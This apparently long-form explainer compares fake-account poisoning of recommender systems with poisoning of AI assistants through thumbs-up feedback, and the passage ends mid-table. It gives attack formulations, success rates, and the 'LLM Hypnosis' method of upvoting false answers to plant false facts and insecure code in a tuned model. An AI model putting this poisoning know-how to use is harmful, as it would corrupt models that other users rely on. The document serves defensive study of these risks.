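# What fake-user attacks on recommender systems show about poisoning AI assistants that learn from user feedback

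## How recommenders and AI assistants learn from their users

A recommender system is software that predicts what each user will like from the recorded behaviour of many users. Online shops, streaming services and news sites use recommenders to decide which products, films or articles to show each user. Anyone who can open accounts can therefore try to distort the predictions. A fake user is an account that an attacker runs to supply training data. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites designs for such attacks from as early as 2004.

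AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now learn partly from their users too. Their makers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, follow-up messages and whole conversations, and may train later models on them. An attacker with many accounts, or one very active account, could therefore try something similar by voting for the answers they want other users to get. How much we can learn about that danger from the history of recommenders depends on how similarly the two kinds of system learn.

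### How one user's ratings change what others see

Collaborative filtering, the classic method of recommendation, recommends films based only on who liked what, not on what the films are about. Suppose four people have rated films from one to five stars, and a site must decide whether to show Film D to Ana.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
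| Carla | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Dan | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

A simple rule predicts Ana's rating of Film D by averaging the ratings it got from users whose ratings of the first three films differ from hers by at most two stars in total. Ben and Carla each differ by one star and Dan by ten, so the rule uses only Ben and Carla. It predicts a 2, and the site will probably show Ana something else. A fifth person, Ema, then joins and rates the films 5, 4, 1 and 5. Her first three ratings match Ana's exactly, so the rule includes her, the average rises to 3, and Film D moves up Ana's list even though Ana has done nothing. If Ema had rated the first three films as Dan did, her five stars for Film D would have left Ana's prediction at 2. The effect of a rating therefore depends on the user's whole profile, meaning the full set of ratings or interactions on record for that user.

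Matrix factorisation reaches a similar result without looking for neighbours. The system gives each user $u$ a short list of numbers $p_u$ and each item $i$ a list of the same length $q_i$, and chooses all these numbers together to solve

$$\min_{p,q}\ \sum_{(u,i)\in K}\left(r_{ui}-p_u\cdot q_i\right)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_u\lVert p_u\rVert^2+\sum_i\lVert q_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the set of ratings on record, $r_{ui}$ is the rating that user $u$ gave item $i$, and the product $p_u\cdot q_i$ is the predicted rating. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the numbers in $p_u$ and $q_i$ small, which makes the system less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning, but after training one of them may correspond to, for example, a taste for comedy.

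Every user's prediction for a film uses the same $q_i$, so one user's rating changes the predictions for others. If user $u$ rates a film higher than predicted by an amount $e$, a training step of size $\eta$ shifts $q_i$ by roughly $\eta e\,p_u$. The prediction for another user $v$ then moves by about $\eta e\,(p_u\cdot p_v)$. The predicted rating rises for users whose numbers resemble $u$'s and falls for users with opposite taste. Modern recommenders use more elaborate models, but Wang and colleagues describe their training in similar general terms, as a search for the representations of users and items that best fit all recorded interactions, including clicks and likes as well as star ratings.

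### Preference tuning

A language model produces text by giving a probability to each possible next word and drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. They later use preference tuning, which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Someone enters a prompt, the model generates a response, a person judges it, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters accordingly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) represents one such exchange as a triple $(x, y, f)$ of prompt, response and feedback, which corresponds to one cell in the table of films. Because all users of the tuned model share its parameters, the update can also change answers for people who never typed that prompt.

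The older way to do this uses a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The developers then fit the reward model $r$ so that the probability of choosing response $y_1$ over $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% predicted chance of being chosen. In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Human votes therefore influence the scores of responses that no human has read.

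Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Let $\pi_{\text{new}}(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to a response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ the probability under a frozen copy of it from before the tuning. The log ratio $s(y)=\log\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\big)$ then measures how much likelier the response has become. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, DPO minimises the average, over all pairs, of

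$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,s(y_w)-\beta\,s(y_l)\big)$$

with $\beta$ controlling how closely the model stays to its frozen copy. Each update makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less so, and the step is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

Pairs are awkward to get from the public, because an assistant normally shows one answer at a time and a person who clicks thumbs-up has compared it with nothing. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) fits that situation. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses, and it needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. In the simplified form that Hillel and colleagues use, with $f=1$ for an upvote and $f=-1$ for a downvote, the loss on a single vote is

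$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,(s(y)-z_0)\big)$$

where $s(y)$ is the same log ratio of new to old probability that appears in DPO, and $z_0$ is a baseline for how far the model as a whole has moved. An upvote pushes the response's probability up relative to that baseline and a downvote pushes it down. On models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO, and that it could do so with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. They also point out that single labels are cheaper and more plentiful than pairs. For a company with millions of users, the thumb button already produces data in the right format.

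### Paid annotators and ordinary users

For years the judgements came mostly from paid annotators who worked through prepared prompts under written guidelines. Trained reviewers still do similar work for Google, rating a subset of chats and suggesting better responses, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Ordinary users write their own prompts, apply their own standards and are not accountable for their ratings. They supply deployment feedback, which means signals collected from people using a released system. This feedback is explicit when a user deliberately rates a response, and implicit when the developer infers a judgement from behaviour, such as keeping an edit or sending a complaint.

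Public chatbots have collected explicit feedback for some time. BlenderBot 3, which Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022, already had thumbs buttons (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023). In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues give the fullest account of how a large company can use such feedback. They studied the Meta AI chatbot, where users can press on a message to leave a heart, called a Love Reaction. From production traffic they collected a million responses, each with the conversation before it and a label for whether it had received a heart, and trained a reward model to predict the hearts. They then tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using three reward models at once, for helpfulness, safety and hearts.

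In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the baseline, and a milder version received 9.7% more. The tone became bubblier, and with too much optimisation the model began ending replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat. Users' clicks had changed how a production chatbot talked, but those clicks came from a whole population of users, and the experiment included no attacker. Han and colleagues do describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". They left adversarial examples in the heart model's training data and relied on the safety reward to offset that model's bias against proper refusals.

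Implicit feedback is far more plentiful. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 26.5% of the messages, users tried again and gave some feedback on the previous answer, while 1.25% were praise. They turned the complaints into DPO pairs by having a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer using the user's comment, then treating the rewrite as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. Unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a user's comment can therefore help shape the wording of the text on which the model trains.

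Other pipelines reduce the user's words to a number. The prompts in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) have a language model read a user's reaction and score the assistant's attempt at 100, 80, 20 or 0. In a later version, the model first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict, since thanks for the effort, sarcasm and silence are not. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, a maker of coding software, ships a model retrained on user responses as often as every five hours.

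Developers have good reason to want user feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked two models to improve flawed answers, with and without seeing the user's feedback. When the errors had been planted, feedback raised the share of answers repaired from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller. On answers from real conversations, the share rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%, though human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic grading of those repairs.

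Two of their other findings show why feedback is hard to use for training. A model that screened the real feedback rated only 48% of it as applicable to everyone who might ask the same question. A user who wants a vegan version of a pasta recipe, for example, has not shown that the recipe was wrong. When only the feedback-informed answer fixed a real user's problem, a strong AI judge picked that answer in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A provider that threw out feedback whenever an AI judge rejected it would therefore lose many honest corrections.

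### What providers collect, and how seldom users rate

The main providers reserve the right to train on both conversations and ratings. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as assistants that collect conversations to improve their responses and offer some way to opt out. Opting out often does not cover ratings. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, but if a user who has opted out gives a thumbs up or down, the entire conversation may be used for training. OpenAI does not train on business or API data by default.

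Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic did not train on customers' chats by default, but that it could use chats in a few cases, including when a user had rated them. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let consumers choose to allow training on their other chats too. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Google trains on chats when a setting called Keep Activity is on. If it is off and the user sends feedback, Google collects the feedback and up to the last 24 hours of chats, and may use them to develop its machine-learning technologies.

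Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account. This protects privacy, but it means the companies must look for suspicious accounts before that step or use some other marker. A company's right to train on votes is weaker evidence that it does so than a description of the training. Meta and Cursor have described such training, as did OpenAI when it disclosed sycophancy, or excessive flattery, in 2025. Hillel and colleagues cite sycophancy as a risk of learning from users.

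Few people use the feedback buttons on AI assistants. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a Love Reaction. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers gave thumbs ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), spread over 2% of conversations. The wording of their messages showed satisfaction or, more often, annoyance in about 8% of turns. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), language learners rated about 3% of the AI comments they viewed on their essays, and 92% of those ratings were likes. In the *Constraining Participation* (2024) survey, 35% of ChatGPT users who gave a reason for not sending feedback had not known that they could.

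Users who rate answers are not a representative sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) cautions that people who give Claude thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings choose to do so, and may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or notably bad.

Each vote carries more weight when few users vote. If honest users rate 0.6% of responses, a fake user who votes on 1,000 responses supplies as many ratings as honest users leave on about 167,000. Developers may magnify this effect when they rebalance their data. Han and colleagues raised the share of messages with hearts from roughly 0.1% of all messages to 10% of training examples, which made a message with a heart about a hundred times more likely to enter the training data than a message without one. A provider can reduce the effect by capping how many votes it accepts from each account. Implicit feedback is harder to swamp because it is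 more common.

### Data poisoning and the argument from precedent

Data poisoning means changing what a model learns by inserting or altering some of its training data. It differs from tricking an assistant with a clever prompt, which affects the conversation at hand, because the change stays in the model and reaches other people. Wang and colleagues formulate the attack on a recommender as two nested problems. The operator trains on the genuine data $\mathcal{D}$ together with the fake users' data $\mathcal{D}_M$ and arrives at parameters $\Theta^*$. The attacker, anticipating this, looks for the fake data that will make those parameters serve the attack best:

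$$\max_{\mathcal{D}_M}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_M,\Theta^*)\quad\text{where}\quad\Theta^*=\arg\min_{\Theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(f_\theta(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_M))$$

An attacker who adds fake profiles to a recommender might want to raise one product's rank or make recommendations worse for everybody. An attack on an assistant can be described the same way, with triples of prompt, response and feedback in place of the fake profiles.

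The argument from precedent is that fake users have long been a problem for recommenders, and assistants now learn from their users too, so the makers of assistants should expect the same attacks. The argument works only if all five of its premises hold for assistants.

1. Ordinary accounts can write to the training signal. The providers' terms make this plausible, with one restriction that recommenders lack: a fake user of a recommender fills in the whole profile, whereas the user of an assistant writes the prompt and the judgement but leaves the response to the model.
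2. Little fake feedback is enough. If an attacker had to outvote the honest public, the size of the big assistants would protect them.
3. The attack costs less than it earns. Accounts, time and the risk of a ban all have a price, and a seller who pushes a product up a ranking has an obvious return to set against it.
4. Fake feedback is hard to tell from honest feedback. Otherwise the provider could delete it before training.
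5. Attackers do this to live systems. Experiments can show that an attack is possible, but only cases from deployed products can show that anyone finds it worth carrying out.

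## What fake users can do to a recommender, and how many it takes

Attackers choose every rating in a fake user's profile, either to promote an item (a push attack) or to demote one (a nuke attack). A publisher might push its own novel or nuke a rival's. Most experiments cover only promotion because, as Yang, Li and colleagues point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), an attacker can also demote an item by promoting others above it.

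Every fake profile gives the target item an extreme rating. The attacker also rates other items, called filler items, either to link the profile to the real users it should influence or to make it look like an ordinary customer's. Attacks differ mainly in how they choose and rate the filler items.

### Profiles designed by hand

Lam and Riedl, in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, warned in 2004 that unscrupulous producers might lie to recommenders to get their products recommended more often than those of competitors. Two years later, a thesis by Williams (2006) covered three standard recipes for pushing an item, the random, average and bandwagon profiles. Researchers still use them as baselines. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, define them, along with a later variant called the segmented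 profile, roughly as follows:

- A random profile gives its filler items scores drawn from around the average of all ratings on the site.
- An average profile draws each filler score from around that item's own average.
- A bandwagon profile gives top marks to the most popular items and treats the remaining fillers like a random profile.
- A segmented profile gives top marks to items that a chosen audience likes, such as horror films, and the lowest marks to its fillers.

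The small film site from the previous section shows why the recipe matters, since a profile counts there only if its first three scores are within two stars of Ana's in total. An attacker who wants Ana to see Film D could try these profiles, taking Film A as the site's blockbuster:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Difference from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? | |
| Random profile | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
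| Average profile | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Bandwagon profile | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The random profile is too far from Ana's tastes, so its five stars for Film D don't affect her predicted rating. The average and bandwagon profiles are both close enough to qualify, though the bandwagon profile would not have been if its random ratings had been slightly different, such as three stars for both B and C. One qualifying profile raises Ana's predicted rating for Film D from 2 to 3, two raise it to 3.5, and three raise it to 3.8. If the last film on her list of recommendations has a predicted rating of 3.7, three qualifying fake accounts are enough to replace it with Film D.

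Suppose that 200 honest users with tastes like Ana's had given Film D two stars, instead of just Ben and Carla. The attacker would then need 262 accounts. Adding a million users with tastes like Dan's would not change that number. The number of accounts needed depends on how many honest ratings of the target compete with the fake ones, and only indirectly on the size of the site.

The profiles that work best on this toy recommender do not always work best on real ones. Gu and colleagues tested the hand-designed profiles on a matrix-factorisation recommender trained on Amazon book ratings, adding one fake user for every 20 real ones. Random profiles put the target into the top ten recommendations of 10.0% of users, compared with 7.3% for bandwagon profiles and 6.9% for average profiles. Segmented profiles reached 18.9%. Matrix factorisation does not depend on finding close neighbours, so a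 profile can have an effect without resembling any particular user.

### Profiles found by optimisation

By 2020 researchers were computing fake profiles instead of following recipes. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, aimed at what a seller would care about, the number of real users who see the product. Their objective is the hit ratio $h(t)$, the fraction of real users whose top $N$ recommendations include the target item $t$ after the recommender has trained on the honest and fake ratings together. Each fake user $v$ rates a set of items $\Omega_v$, consisting of the target and at most $n$ fillers, and the attacker solves

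$$\max\ h(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\Omega_v|\le n+1,\quad r_{vi}\in\{0,1,\dots,r_{\max}\}$$

Computing an exact solution is impractical because the attacker would have to try every set of fillers and every combination of scores, retraining the recommender each time. Fang and colleagues therefore build the fake users one at a time and approximate the rest.

They begin by replacing the hit ratio with a smooth quantity that a computer can reduce step by step. Let $\hat r_{ui}$ be user $u$'s predicted rating of item $i$, $\Gamma_u$ the items now on that user's list, and $w_v$ the fake user's ratings, which may take fractional values for the moment. The attacker minimises

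$$\sum_{u\in S}\sum_{i\in\Gamma_u} g(\hat r_{ui}-\hat r_{ut})+\eta\lVert w_v\rVert_1,\qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}$$

The function $g$ is close to 1 when a listed item ranks above the target and close to 0 when it ranks below, so the double sum is roughly the number of items still ranked above the target. The $\eta$ term moves most of the fake user's ratings towards zero, which leaves a short list of useful fillers.

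The attacker also needs to know how the predictions would change if a fake rating changed, without retraining the recommender to find out. Fang and colleagues derive this from the fact that a fully trained model sits at a minimum of its loss. In the notation of the previous section, with $p_u$ for a user's numbers and $q_i$ for an item's, the result is

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial w_{vi}}=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{u}p_up_u^\top+p_vp_v^\top\Big)^{-1}p_v$$

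where the sum runs over the users who have already rated item $i$. Each additional rater enlarges the matrix in brackets and shrinks its inverse, so a fake rating moves a much-rated item less than an obscure one. The 200 honest neighbours in the toy example protected Film D in the same way.

The influence function is a shortcut for choosing $S$, the set of real users on whom the attack concentrates. It estimates how the target's predicted ratings would shift if one user's rating of one item disappeared from the training data. For user $k$'s rating of item $j$, the estimated effect on user $o$'s prediction is

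$$\frac{1}{|K|}\,\nabla\hat r_{ot}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{kj}$$

where $|K|$ is the number of ratings on record. The last factor is the gradient of that rating's training loss, which measures its pull on the model. The inverse of the curvature matrix $H$ converts the pull into a change in the model's parameters, and the first gradient converts that change into a change in the prediction. Fang and colleagues add up the sizes of these effects over all of a user's ratings and keep the 400 users with the highest totals.

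At the end, the attacker keeps the 20 fillers with the largest computed ratings and discards the ratings. The fake user gives the target the maximum score and, to look normal, gives each filler a random rating near that item's average. The result is an average profile with carefully chosen fillers.

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on 11,534 Yelp users and 8,844 buyers of digital music on Amazon, with ten randomly chosen target items in each dataset. The table gives the share of real users who had the target in their top ten recommendations, at different ratios of fake to real users.

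| Fake users | None | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.15% | 6.4% | 22.6% | 44.2% | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| Amazon Music | 0.17% | 5.4% | 15.2% | 25.7% | 41.7% | 60.2% |

About 58 fake accounts on Yelp multiplied the target's audience by 150. An older attack that picked its fillers at random achieved much of that effect, reaching 16.2% of Yelp users with the same number of accounts. Optimisation helped most when fake accounts were scarce. With 0.3% fake users, the optimised attack reached 6.4% of users and the older attack 2.2%, but with 5% the two were nearly level. The influence function added little, since the attack reached 22.6% when optimised over the chosen 400 real users and 23.0% when optimised over all of them. An adapted version also worked on a recommender that follows random walks through a graph of users and items, where 0.5% fake users got the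 target recommended to 15.1% of Yelp users.

These figures assume an attacker who knows every rating on the site and the recommender's settings. The attack weakened as Fang and colleagues hid more of the ratings from the attacker, but it still beat the older attacks. Hiding how many numbers the recommender used to describe each user made little difference.

### Profiles written by language-model agents

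Agent4SR, an attack by Gu and colleagues, needs no rating data. It gives GPT-4o-mini the target's title and category and prompts it to describe a person who would love the product, including their age, occupation and interests. The model then checks whether that person would really want the product, and the process starts again if not. The model picks a varied set of the personas that pass. An agent playing each persona browses the items that the site displays, chooses some to rate and writes reviews of them. The reviews mention features that the item shares with the target. For example, an agent promoting a large gaming screen might praise a game controller as "deeply immersive".

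The agents' advantage over other methods varied. With 5% fake users, they got the target shown to 18.9% of users of the Amazon Books recommender, nearly twice as many as random profiles but no more than segmented ones. On a smaller set of pet products, segmented profiles did better, reaching 11.6% of users to the agents' 9.3%. Recommenders that also learned from the text of reviews were much harder to manipulate. On these, the target reached at most 2.7% of users on any of the three datasets, although the agents still did better than the other methods in most tests. The main advance is that an outsider who can see only a product page can now match attacks that use statistics about the site's ratings.

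Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, put such agents under a coordinator, which checks the recommendations its fake accounts receive and changes tactics accordingly. Some accounts keep rating the target directly if this improves its rank. If it doesn't, the coordinator infers that the recommender probably works on a graph, and directs accounts to "bridge items" that the target's real customers have also used. Other accounts rate ordinary products as cover or stay idle.

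On MovieLens-100K, a public set of 100,000 film ratings, the coordinated group put unpopular films into the top ten for 4.0% of a matrix-factorisation recommender's users. The best earlier attack reached 1.4% of users and bandwagon profiles reached 0.6%, compared with 0.2% without an attack. On Amazon data, the group reached 1.6% of users and the best earlier attack 0.6%. These figures are far below those of Fang and colleagues, perhaps partly because Nguyen and colleagues' recommenders learn only whether a user interacted with an item. A fake account therefore cannot make an obscure film look exceptional by giving it five stars.

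The coordinator can learn from its own accounts only if the recommender takes in new ratings during the attack. Gu and colleagues doubt that attackers can often get such regular feedback.

### Coordinated use of "Not Interested"

Many platforms let users reject a recommendation with a button such as "Not Interested". De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, studied what a coordinated group could do with it. They looked at a recently proposed type of recommender that uses these clicks to guarantee a limit on unwanted content. The system estimates the risk $r(i,u)$ that user $u$ will reject item $i$ and removes the item if $1-r(i,u)$ is below a threshold $\lambda$. To set the threshold, it takes past data on $Q$ users, computes the average share $\hat R(\lambda)$ of their recommendations that they flagged, and picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

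$$\frac{Q}{Q+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{Q+1}\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of unwanted items that the platform will tolerate.

A small group can affect everyone because all users share the same threshold. Suppose the platform tolerates 0.5% unwanted items, and 40 of 4,000 users flag everything they are shown. Those 40 push the average to 1% even if nobody else complains, so the system must tighten the filter for all 4,000. The attackers do best by flagging items with a low estimated risk, because the filter removes everything riskier before it reaches them. The system then replaces the removed items with videos that people have already watched without complaint.

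De Toni and colleagues simulated this with data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform whose users flag only about 0.002% of videos. In the worst case, 40 attackers (1% of the users in the data) flagged no more than 1% of the videos they saw and cut the quality of other users' recommendations by up to 20%. Quality here is nDCG, a score that rises when relevant items appear nearer the top of the list. Up to 80% of the videos recommended to other users were repeats.

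That worst case requires attackers to know the platform's hidden risk scores. Attackers who don't know them could flag the videos with the most likes, since like counts are public. In a test with about eight attackers who flagged a tenth of their videos, this cut nDCG by 2%, compared with 10% for attackers who knew the scores.

The group could do damage but could not direct it at a chosen category. When the attackers flagged every video in one category, that category lost no more exposure than when they flagged the same number of videos at random, because the threshold depends on how many items people flag, not which ones. De Toni and colleagues also tested a remedy that gives each user a separate threshold, so that an attacker's clicks affect only the attacker's own feed. Repeats in other people's feeds fell by about 99%.

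Real users can also run such a campaign. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), Baumann and Mendler-Dünner studied fans who promote a song by changing the order of their own playlists. According to De Toni and colleagues, a group controlling as little as 0.01% of the training data could significantly raise the visibility of a little-known artist. Both studies involve weak or sparse signals, where a few people acting together can stand out. The playlist study retrained the recommender on the changed data, whereas De Toni and colleagues left the recommender unchanged and recalculated only the threshold.

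### How far the numbers carry over to large platforms

Experimenters usually report the number of fake users as a percentage of real ones, most often between 0.3% and 5%. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that sceptics find these percentages reassuring, because even 1% of a platform with a million users is 10,000 accounts. They therefore looked for an attack that needs fewer accounts. The attacker first finds a "trigger" item that is easy to promote to the intended audience. The fake users then rate both the trigger and the target item, so that the recommender learns to associate the two and the trigger's popularity helps promote the target.

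The table compares some of these attacks with the average number of honest ratings or interactions per item in the same dataset. It uses Fang and colleagues' test with 0.5% fake users and Mao and colleagues' test with 0.1%. Mao and colleagues calculate that percentage from the half of the users on whom they designed the attack.

| Study and dataset | Real users | Fake users | Honest ratings per item | Users shown the target |
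|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, Yelp | 11,534 | 58 | 20 | 0.15% → 22.6% |
| Fang and colleagues, Amazon Music | 8,844 | 44 | 6 | 0.17% → 15.2% |
| Gu and colleagues, Amazon Books | 3,441 | 172 | 12 | 18.9% after the attack |
| Mao and colleagues, Amazon Books | 21,965 | 10 | 8 | 0% → 1.1% |
| Mao and colleagues, Steam games | 31,971 | 15 | 34 | 0% → 0.8% |
| Mao and colleagues, MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 3 | 233 | 5.4% → 6.5% |

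In the experiments with large effects, fake users were a tiny minority of the site's users but a large majority of those who had rated the target. A typical Yelp item in the data had 20 honest ratings, and the attack added 58 perfect ratings. Where Mao and colleagues used far fewer accounts, the effects were small in absolute terms, though still larger than those of a comparable older attack. Their test with a single fake user on MovieLens-1M is too weak to count as evidence, because the target's audience rose from 5.8% to 6.2%, which is less than the difference between their two runs without an attack.

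The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many fake users an attack on a large platform would need. A few hundred fake accounts would have trouble moving a bestseller with 50,000 honest ratings but might easily move a new product with ten, however many customers the platform has. This is an extrapolation, because Fang and colleagues varied the number of fake users but not the size of the site. The largest dataset in the table has about 32,000 users, and the experimenters had usually removed people and products with very few ratings.

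Many attacks also assume more knowledge than an outsider would have. *Spattack* (2025) criticises earlier work for giving the attacker all or most of the site's interaction records, which real platforms keep private or scattered. Yang and colleagues make the same criticism and add that a platform may deliberately distort the data it releases. This is a serious objection to the full-knowledge results of Fang and colleagues. It applies less to Mao and colleagues, whose attacker works from part of the data, and hardly at all to Agent4SR.

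Nearly all of these experiments also take place offline. The experimenter adds the fake profiles to a fixed dataset, trains a recommender once and counts how often the attack succeeds. A real platform may combine several models, update them often and limit how many accounts one person can open. Mao and colleagues say they did not test their attack against such safeguards or against bot detection. These omissions make the attacks look stronger than they would be in practice.

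Offline tests can also understate an attack, because they leave out the real customers who respond to it. Someone who buys a promoted product adds a genuine data point in its favour. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) raises this possibility for sites where popular items get more exposure, and cites earlier work by Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian in which a single bot swayed a group's outcome through a recommender. Yang and colleagues cite experiments outside simulation that successfully attacked YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp.

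## What an ordinary user's votes can do to a language model

A fake user has less control over an AI assistant than over a recommender. An attacker with an ordinary user's access can write prompts and give feedback but cannot write the model's responses or alter its training data directly. A privileged attacker can insert complete training examples, including the responses.

This restriction was one reason to think votes from the public were fairly harmless. A thumbs-up can only strengthen something the model has already written, and what the model learns from one odd conversation might affect only similar conversations. Many researchers also thought preference tuning could change a model's tone and refusals but not its knowledge. Hilel and colleagues, at MIT and IBM Research, tested these assumptions in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker can only chat with the model and press the thumb buttons,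 and wants the model to tell other people something false, such as that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle.

### Why the model must be unsure

Hilel and colleagues' attacker words a request so that the model sometimes gives a false answer and sometimes an honest one. The attacker upvotes the false answers and can also downvote the honest ones. The more obvious attack, ordering the model to repeat a false sentence and upvoting the result, fails because the model is already almost certain to obey, so an upvote can hardly make that response more likely.

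A little calculus shows why this works. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability $p$ and the honest one with probability $1-p$, and write $p=\sigma(\theta)$, so that $\theta$ measures how strongly the model leans towards the false answer. A vote moves $\theta$ in proportion to the slope of the log probability of the response that received it:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\log p=1-p,\qquad \frac{d}{d\theta}\log(1-p)=-p$$

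An upvote for the false answer therefore raises $\theta$ in proportion to $1-p$, and a downvote for the honest answer raises it in proportion to $p$. At the start of tuning, the KTO loss multiplies both by the same constant. If $p$ is 1, the upvote changes nothing. If $p$ is tiny, an upvote has nearly its full effect, but the attacker almost never gets a false answer to upvote. Since the false answer appears in a fraction $p$ of attempts, the average gain per prompt from upvotes is $p(1-p)$:

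| Chance of the false answer | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain per prompt | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Downvoting the honest answers adds the same amount again. The split between false and honest answers does not have to be exactly even. On a poster about the work, Hilel and colleagues report that the attacker's request produced the false answer 43% of the time from GPT-5, 47% from Qwen 2.5 and 68% from Zephyr-7B. By the formula above, Zephyr-7B's 68% still gives 87% of the maximum gain. The GPT-5 figure covers only the step of generating answers, since the researchers could not retrain GPT-5 on the votes.

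The attacker must also change the answers to prompts that other people write. Call the attacker's prompt $x_a$, an ordinary question $x_o$ and the false answer $y$. A small training step of size $\eta$ that makes $y$ likelier after $x_a$ changes its log probability after $x_o$ by roughly

$$\eta\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x_a)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x_o)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for a response and the gradients run over all its parameters. The product $p_u\cdot p_v$, which carried one user's rating over to another user in matrix factorisation, has the same form. The change carries over well when both prompts draw on the same parameters in the same way. For this reason Hilel and colleagues tried a version in which the attacker's prompt also contains the ordinary question. An outsider cannot compute the product for a commercial model and has to guess. *Efficient Preference Poisoning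 Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) makes a related point about votes in general: they are discrete and shape the model only indirectly, so the effect of a single corrupted vote is harder to analyse than in older attacks on reinforcement learning.

### Results in multiple-choice tests

Hilel and colleagues used KTO to tune Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The main experiment used 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated responses that stood in for the votes of honest users. They gave the tuned model questions with two options, such as which of two statements about wags is correct. An attack counted as successful on a question if the model assigned the false statement a higher probability than the honest one.

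To set an upper limit, a privileged attacker first inserted whole examples about two invented animals. The tuned model then preferred the false statement in 97% of questions, so upvotes can teach a model factual claims as well as style. The attacker with an ordinary user's access reached 51%, or 65% when the prompts included the ordinary question.

| Test | Ordinary examples | Poisoned examples | False option preferred before | After |
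|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, privileged attacker | 1,800 | 200 | 5% | 97% |
| Invented animals, ordinary user | 1,800 | 200 | 5% | 51% |
| Same, with the ordinary question included | 1,800 | 200 | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 2,000 | 1,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 10,000 | 1,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

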